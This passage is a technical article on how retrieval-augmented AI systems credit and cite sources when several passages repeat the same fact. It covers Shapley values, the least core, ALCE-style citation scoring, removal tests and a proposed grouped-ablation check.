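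$$u_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i\in N}u_i=1,\qquad \sum_{i\in S}u_i\ge v(S)\ \text{ for every group } S$$

In the two-step example, A and C can produce the answer without B, so $u_A+u_C\ge 1$. All the shares sum to 1, so B gets nothing. Likewise, A gets nothing because B and C can produce the answer without it. The core therefore contains only one division, which gives everything to C.

This happens because either A or B is enough alongside C. If A received 0.1, B and C would have 0.9 between them, although they could earn 1 without A. If the three were people bargaining, C could offer B a little more than B had and keep the rest. A could then make C a similar offer, and the bidding would continue until neither A nor B had anything left. The Shapley values don't meet the core's conditions here because they give A and C a total of 5/6, which is 1/6 less than the two could earn by themselves.

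The result matches the leave-one-out scores, 1 for C and 0 for A and B. If extra passages never hurt and $v$ is always 0 or 1, the core gives all the credit to the passages whose removal would lose the answer. If there are no such passages, the core is empty, as Harris and colleagues note.

The core is empty in the either-or example because A and B could each earn 1 alone, but there is only 1 to divide. Harris and colleagues therefore use the *least core*, which allows every group to receive up to $\varepsilon$ less than it could earn alone and makes $\varepsilon$ as small as possible. A and B must each receive at least $1-\varepsilon$, so $2(1-\varepsilon)\le 1$. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 1/2, and A and B get 1/2 each.

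The least core doesn't discourage copying either. When A publishes twice, each of the three passages must receive at least $1-\varepsilon$. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ rises to 2/3, so each passage gets 1/3 and A's owner again gets 2/3.

Harris and colleagues prefer the least core to the Shapley value because it gives groups of creators as little reason as possible to leave. This argument is good if publishers can withdraw their work and negotiate separately. But the outcome depends on who negotiates with whom. If the owners of A and B act together in the two-step example, the answer needs both the pair and C, so every division of credit between the pair and C is in the core.

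Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera point out in *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) that the least core can contain many divisions, so choosing one requires another rule. Harris and colleagues choose the most equal division, which minimises the sum of the squared shares. A and B get 1/2 between them if we treat them as one party, but nothing if they compete.

Finding the least core requires a condition for every possible group of documents, which means more than four billion conditions for 32 documents. When $v$ is always 0 or 1 and adding documents never lowers it, the conditions for the minimal sufficient sets are enough, because every other group with $v = 1$ contains one of those sets. These sets are usually unknown, so the method starts with the conditions for a few groups and finds the best division of credit under them. It then searches for a group that this division gives too little credit,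 adds that group's condition, and repeats until it finds no such group.

Harris and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Flash on questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require information from several web documents. With 32 documents per question, a version that searched at random for groups of documents with too little credit needed a median of about 2,200 model calls. An earlier sampling method needed 8,192 calls for results of similar quality. Versions that asked a language model to suggest these groups needed far fewer calls, but they missed more of the documents labelled as sufficient on their own, up to 47 percent.

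The remaining shortfalls were large. In a second, synthetic set of questions, either one document or a particular combination of others was enough to give the answer. This is the either-or example with the combination in place of B, so even the best possible division leaves one side short by 1/2. With ten documents, the smallest shortfall the researchers found was indeed 0.5. On BrowseComp-Plus, the shortfall was about 0.64, close to the 2/3 expected from three competing sources, although errors in the model's answers could also raise it.

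They created the synthetic questions partly because BrowseComp-Plus contained verbatim repeats, which violated their assumption that each document was unique. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the least core behaves when one creator copies another.

### When does repetition deserve extra credit?

So far, a second source for the same fact has added nothing to $v$. An appendix to *MaxShapley* relaxes this with a *coverage game*. Think of the content of an answer as an area, and of each source $i$ as covering a part of it, $A_i$. Each point $x$ has an importance $\rho(x)$, and $h(x)$ sources cover it. A *coverage curve* $g$ gives the value of having $t$ sources at a point, with $g(0)=0$. The theorem states that the Shapley value of source $i$ is

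$$\phi_i=\int_{A_i}\rho(x)\,\frac{g(h(x))}{h(x)}\,dx$$

We can prove this one point at a time. In a random order of arrival, a source is equally likely to take any position from 1 to $h$ among the $h$ sources that cover the point. The source in position $r$ adds $g(r)-g(r-1)$. The average of these differences over all positions is $g(h)/h$, so the sources share the point's value equally. *MaxShapley*'s standard method is the special case in which $g$ is 1 for one or more sources.

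To reward corroboration, the appendix suggests the curve

$$g(t)=1+\lambda(t-1)\quad\text{for } t\ge 1$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much each additional source is worth compared with the first. For three sources that fully support one fact, the results are:

| $\lambda$ | Value of the fact | Each source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

This also makes copying more profitable. Suppose an answer gives the bridge's date, which A and B state, and its length, which only E states. The table shows how the credit changes when A publishes a second copy:

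| | A's share, before and after | B's share, before and after | E's share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 25% → 33% | 25% → 17% | 50% → 50% |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 30% → 44% | 30% → 22% | 40% → 33% |

With $\lambda=0$, the credit A gains comes only from B. With $\lambda=0.5$, the second copy makes the date look more valuable, so A also gains credit at the expense of E, which reports a different fact.

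*MaxShapley* warns that a corroboration reward can mislead when the retrieved passages are copies, syndicated articles or light rewrites. It suggests removing duplicates, clustering the sources or capping $g$. In this example, a cap of 1.5 would keep E at 40 percent, but A would still rise to 40 percent and B would fall to 20 percent. Counting each group of dependent sources once would leave all three shares unchanged.

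### Why copies add no confidence

Suppose the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1913, the two years start out equally likely, and any source that checks for itself gives the right year 90 percent of the time. Such a source is nine times as likely to report 1931 if the bridge opened in 1931 than if it opened in 1913, so each independent report of 1931 multiplies the odds by nine. The probability that the bridge opened in 1931 is 90 percent after one report, 98.8 percent after two and 99.9 percent after three.

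A newspaper that reprints the first report would print 1931 whether or not the date was right, so the probability that 1931 is correct stays at 90 percent. If there is an even chance that the second source copied the first, the two reports together make the date 94 percent likely.

These figures also help to choose a curve. The first report adds 40 percentage points of probability, the second 8.8 and the third 1.1, so a curve with $\lambda=0.5$ gives the later reports too much credit, and no straight line fits. In log-odds, however, every independent report adds the same amount, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$. The right reward depends on whether the payer values confidence in the answer or the amount of evidence behind it.

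Agreement between two sources reveals little about whether one copied the other, because accurate sources agree anyway. Shared mistakes are much more informative. Suppose each source is right 90 percent of the time as before, but its errors fall evenly on 20 wrong years:

| What the two sources report | Probability if independent | Probability if one copied |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the right year | 0.81 | 0.90 |
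| Both give the same wrong year | 0.0005 | 0.10 |

Two sources are only 1.1 times as likely to give the same right year if one copied the other than if neither did, but they are 200 times as likely to give the same wrong year. A single question will rarely reveal a shared error. A search company would have to compare the two sources on many facts, including some with known answers, and could do so before any user asks a question.

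Matching phrases, agency credit lines and links between pages would also help detect copying, but each can fail. A language model can reword an article until little of the original phrasing remains. Two newspapers may have taken the date from the same press release, which isn't in the collection. Even if neither copied the other and their wording differs, their reports count as only one piece of evidence for the date.

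Even a shared mistake doesn't show which source came first. A rule that credits the original reporter depends on knowing the order, although grouping dependent sources together doesn't. The publication date on a web page may not settle the order, because it may be the date of the page's last update.

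## How should citations be checked when several passages say the same thing?

Suppose an AI search service answers "The Pellin Bridge opened in 1931" and cites passage A, while passage B, also in the context, gives the same date. A support check compares A with the claim to see whether A supports it. A removal test runs the model again without A to see whether the answer relied on A. The citation can pass the support check but fail the removal test only because the model can still get the date from B, so the two results need separate scores.

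### How ALCE scores support

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions that scores citations automatically. A model answers each question from 100-word passages and can cite up to three of them for each statement. A second model then judges whether the cited text *entails* the statement, meaning the statement follows from that text alone.

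Let $K$ be the set of passages cited for a statement $s$, and let $\varphi(X,s)$ be 1 if the passages in $X$, joined together, entail $s$, and 0 if they don't. The rules are:

- *Citation recall*: a statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and $\varphi(K,s)=1$. Otherwise it scores 0.
- *Irrelevance*: a citation $c$ is irrelevant if $\varphi(\{c\},s)=0$ and $\varphi(K\setminus\{c\},s)=1$. In words, it doesn't support the statement alone, and the other citations still support the statement without it.
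- *Citation precision*: a citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.

Suppose the answer about the Pellin Bridge cites A, B and the irrelevant D. A plain removal rule would reject any citation that the others can replace. The two rules give different results for A and B:

| Citation | Supports the claim alone | Others suffice without it | ALCE | Plain removal rule |
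|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | accepts | rejects |
| B | yes | yes | accepts | rejects |
| D | no | yes | rejects | rejects |

The plain rule rejects all three citations, although two of them state the date. Gao and colleagues chose the more lenient rule because people often cite redundant sources to add credibility, and readers may want several sources for a critical claim such as medical advice.

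The protection disappears when a claim combines facts from different passages. Suppose the statement is "The longest bridge in Orvane opened in 1931" and the answer cites A and B, which both give the bridge's opening date, and C, which says it is the longest. ALCE counts A as irrelevant because A doesn't support the statement alone, and B and C support it without A. B is irrelevant for the same reason. Only C passes, so the average precision is 1/3. If the answer had cited only A and C, both would have passed, so adding B, a second correct source for the date, lowers the precision from 1 to 1/3.

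Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule overlooks citations that only partially support a statement. One remedy is to remove B, the copy of A, before testing whether A contributes. It does, because A and C together support the statement, but C alone doesn't.

### Newer benchmarks disagree about redundant citations

ALCE's rules are still used. For example, *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports ALCE recall and precision for a small add-on model that produces citations. Other recent benchmarks treat extra copies differently.

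In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge citations against all ten retrieved passages, including those the answer didn't cite. The annotators first edited the citations, deleting any that were misleading, substandard or redundant, and adding any that supplied missing evidence, greater precision or a more credible source. They then rated each statement's citations from 1 to 5.

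Here an unnecessary copy counts as a fault, but a fairly small one. Annotators deleted redundant evidence in 4.5 percent of their decisions and added missing evidence in 11.3 percent. Xu and colleagues estimated that additions lowered the rating more than the corresponding deletions did.

Annotators who see all the passages can also choose between sources that support the same claim. In the paper's example, an answer cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia, although a physics book would be more credible. The script would pass ALCE's test because the test doesn't compare it with the other retrieved passages.

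The automatic version of this method had a correlation of 0.73 with the annotators' ratings of statements, compared with 0.42 for a score based on ALCE's precision and recall. Part of the gain probably comes from using a stronger judge, GPT-4o, since a simpler recall score that also uses GPT-4o reached 0.61. The comparison doesn't isolate redundant citations, so it doesn't show which treatment of them is closer to human judgment.

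The problem is more serious in benchmarks that compare citations with a fixed list of correct ones. A system loses credit if it cites a copy that isn't on the list. If the list contains several copies of one fact, a system also loses credit for citing only one of them. MMDocRAG, which has 15 candidates per question, is one such benchmark. Yuan and colleagues found listed items that repeated each other in 46 percent of the MMDocRAG questions they examined.

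Rescoring 91 published systems on the same 200 questions, with full recall for citing any copy of the required fact, reversed the order of 11.4 percent of all pairs among the 65 strongest systems. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 20th to 4th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th. The original score had favoured systems that listed every copy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited almost five items per question, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models cited about two.

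The ranking changed mostly because systems no longer had to cite every listed copy. Accepting unlisted copies as correct had little effect by itself.

### False alarms from removing one citation

A simple way to test whether the model relied on a cited passage is to remove the passage and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the citation counts as *unfaithful* under this test, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. In the either-or example, that result is wrong whichever of A and B the model cites, because the other passage still supplies the date.

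EVICT (2026) uses this test to decide when a model should decline to answer. It masks the region of a document that the model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. The paper lists duplicated evidence as a case where the test fails. Yuan and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by treating the benchmark's listed evidence as the cited region. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the test would have withheld 86 percent of correct answers when the pages contained another copy of the fact, compared with 16 percent when they didn't.

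Some of those answers may not have depended on the document at all. The clearest false alarms are the 41 to 56 percent of correct answers, depending on the model, that stayed correct after this masking but not when every known copy was masked. These figures don't measure how often a deployed system would make this mistake, because real citations may point to the wrong place. When Qwen2.5-VL had to mark its own evidence, only 18 percent of the usable regions overlapped the fact.

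A cutoff on attribution scores can cause the same error. Yuan and colleagues ran *ContextCite* on the text of these pages. Listed evidence scored about a third as high when the fact had a copy as when it did not. The combined score of all the copies was about as high as the score of a single source. Adding up the copies' scores before applying a cutoff would have helped here, although even the sum becomes small when there are many copies.

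Benchmarks that use masking to choose their correct answers can hide this problem by leaving out many of the questions on which single removals mislead. DocAttriBench treats as correct the part of a page whose removal most affects the answer, and filters out ambiguous cases. Of the questions that Yuan and colleagues had examined, it kept 68 percent of those without a copy and 37 percent of those with one.

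Models also misjudge what a missing source would change. Javadov and colleagues gave models only one of two inputs and asked what they would answer with both. On one task, supplying the missing input changed a median of 70.1 percent of answers, but the median rate of change the models predicted was at most 9.6 percent on any task.

### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write an answer first and search for citations afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a search then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. On one set of questions, citation recall was 26.7 percent, meaning that about a quarter of the statements were fully supported by a passage the model had never seen. Those citations can help a reader verify the claims, but the answer didn't rely on them.

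Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, looked for similar behaviour in a model that reads the passages before it answers. They define a citation as faithful if the passage was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. *Post-rationalisation* is their term for a model answering without regard to the passages and then finding one that fits. Their test has three steps:

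1. Cohere's Command R+ answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

They counted only cases in which the second answer repeated the phrase. When they appended the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage 12 percent of the time. The rate was 57 percent for passages the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else.

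Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the rate at which the model cited passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

The test also doesn't control for duplicates. Suppose A and B both give the bridge's date, the model cites A, and the researchers append "1931" to B. If the model now cites B, the citation is correct, but the test would still count it as post-rationalisation. This could explain part of the gap between 12 and 57 percent, since a relevant passage is much more likely than a random one to repeat the fact. The gap could also arise because an appended phrase looks less out of place in a passage on the same topic.

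To help separate these explanations, the researchers could exclude passages that already support the statement. They could also rerun the model without the appended phrase to see how often it cites the passage anyway.

Even without duplicates, a citation to the altered passage doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The originally cited passage is still in the context, so the model may have taken the answer from it, then added a second citation by matching words. To show that the model didn't need the context to answer, a tester would have to remove the original passage and all its copies.

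If the information in a cited passage changes, Wallat and colleagues expect a faithful model either to change its statement or to reach the same statement another way, such as from different evidence. So if the answer stays the same after passage A is removed, that doesn't prove the citation to A was unfaithful.

### Training a model on removal tests

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use ablations to train a model to cite better. The method removes all the sentences cited for a statement at once, then separately keeps only those sentences. If $E$ is the cited text and $v$ is the log-probability of the statement, the reward has two parts:

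$$\text{drop}=v(N)-v(N\setminus E),\qquad \text{hold}=v(E)-v(N)$$

The drop is large if the statement becomes unlikely without the cited text. The hold is close to zero if the cited text alone keeps the statement likely, and negative if it doesn't. The term $v(N)$ cancels when the two are added, so the total reward is

$$v(E)-v(N\setminus E)$$

The either-or example gives these values:

| Cited passages | Drop | Hold | Reward |
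|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Citing only A passes the second test, because A is enough to support the answer, but fails the first because B remains. Citing both A and B passes both tests. With the earlier probabilities for "1931" (0.02 with no copy, 0.95 with one and 0.97 with two), the reward is 0 for citing one copy and 3.88 for citing both. The method therefore favours citing every copy, even if the reader needs only one.

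This preference depends on the rest of the citation. In the two-step example, citing A and C earns the full reward of 1 because removing C is enough to lose the answer, so adding B doesn't increase the reward. In general, the reward is highest when the cited passages are enough for the answer and the uncited passages aren't.

Citing the whole context always meets that condition, so Chuang and colleagues limit the length. They sample ten possible citations for each statement, discard any longer than 384 tokens (unless they consist of a single sentence) and keep the one with the highest reward. They then train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. If the original citation is shorter, they pad it with random nearby sentences so that the model doesn't simply learn to cite more text. Even with this padding, the model still has an incentive to cite copies, because a copy gets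 a higher reward than a random sentence.

When many passages repeat a fact, the reward gives little guidance. If five passages state the date, citing four of them earns 0, the same as citing one, and only citing all five earns 1. The ten samples contained only 4.8 different citations on average, so a complete list might never appear among them. Small differences in wording would then determine which citation is chosen.

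On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long documents, training followed by sampling raised the combined precision and recall score from 73.8 to 79.1. The average citation length also rose, from 83.5 to 94.7 tokens. The longer citations may include more copies of the same fact, or may equally include evidence that had been missing. The benchmark's judge checks whether each cited text supports the statement, so a redundant copy wouldn't normally lower the score.

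Ablation scores can also affect which passages a retriever learns to find. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear surrogate to random ablations, sorts passages into three clusters by score, and trains the retriever to prefer passages in the top cluster to those in the bottom one. If five passages repeat the answer, a surrogate fitted to fair-coin ablations gives each a weight of only 1/16. Noise could then put them in the bottom cluster, and the retriever would learn to avoid passages that answer the question. The retriever improved results on most of the tasks tested, but there are no separate results for repeated passages.

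### Checking facts instead of single passages

Removing all copies of a fact together avoids most of these false alarms. Testing each copy without the others then shows which passages could have supplied the fact. The following procedure combines the methods described here and has not itself been tested.

Suppose the context has ten passages and the question is "When did the longest bridge in Orvane open, and how long is it?" The answer is "It opened in 1931 and is 640 metres long", with citations to passage A for the date and passage E for the length.

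1. **Group the passages by fact.** Compare each passage with the three facts behind the answer. C says which bridge is the longest. A, B, F and G appear to give its date, and E, H and I give its length. D and J give none of these facts. This step needs up to 30 comparisons of text but no ablations.
2. **Run the two extremes.** Measure the probabilities of "1931" and "640" with all ten passages and with none. This takes two calls to the model.
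3. **Remove each group.** Remove the three groups one at a time, then remove D and J together. This takes four calls.
4. **Test each member without its copies.** To test A, remove B, F and G and leave everything else in place. Do the same for the other date and length passages, which takes seven calls in total. C has no copies, so it needs no further test.
5. **Report the alternatives.** List the passages that can each supply a fact, and state the cutoff for counting the answer as kept.

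Suppose G says only that the bridge opened "between the wars". The 13 calls could give these results:

| Passages removed | Calls | "1931" | "640" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | high | high |
| All ten | 1 | low | low |
| C | 1 | low | low |
| A, B, F, G | 1 | low | high |
| E, H, I | 1 | high | low |
| D, J | 1 | high | high |
| All date passages except A, B or F | 3 | high | high |
| All date passages except G | 1 | low | high |
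| All length passages except E, H or I | 3 | high | high |

The date therefore depends on C together with any one of A, B and F. The length depends on C together with any one of E, H and I. G isn't an alternative for the date, although the first step grouped it with A, B and F.

The citations to A and E are sound but incomplete, because neither passage says that this is the longest bridge. The answer should also cite C. The results don't show which of A, B and F the model read, or whether those three are independent sources.

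Removing one passage at a time would take 11 calls and find only C. Testing every subset would take 1,024 calls. Each passage added to the context doubles the number of subsets but adds at most two calls to the grouped procedure.

Yuan and colleagues tested something close to the third step. In their method, a model extracts the fact from the cited region, searches for other regions that might contain it, and checks each one before masking them all. With three models answering the questions, this closed about 78 percent of the gap in effect between masking one region and masking every copy the annotators found. Masking an equal amount of unrelated text had little effect.

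Grouping is the weakest part of the procedure. If the detector misses one copy, the model may still give the same answer from it, which makes the whole group look unnecessary. The detector that Yuan and colleagues used found only 55 percent of the pages with copies. If a detector found each copy independently at that rate, it would find all three of a passage's copies only 17 percent of the time. Copies may be easier to find among ten retrieved passages than in a long document, but the chance of missing at least one still rises quickly with the number of copies.

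If the model still answers "1931" when the date group is removed, but not when all ten passages are removed, one more call can test D and J by removing them along with the date group. If the answer then disappears, one of those two passages probably contained a missed copy of the date.

Grouping too much text causes the opposite error. Yuan and colleagues also tried masking every block that contained a matching name, number or phrase, without checking its meaning. This removed the answer about as reliably as masking the annotated copies, but it masked three times as much text as the version that checked meaning. When the fact had no known copy, it made 9.5 percent of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 3.3 percent for the checked version.

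For facts that the model already knows, putting the same false value in every copy is a better test than removal.

Removing a passage also shifts the position of those that remain, unless neutral text of the same length replaces it. Repeating the calls with the passages in a different order shows whether a result depends on the original order, but takes about twice as many calls. Some variation will remain even with these checks. When Yuan and colleagues masked random lines instead of evidence, 3.7 to 10.1 percent of answers changed, so one changed answer is only weak evidence that the model relied on the removed text.
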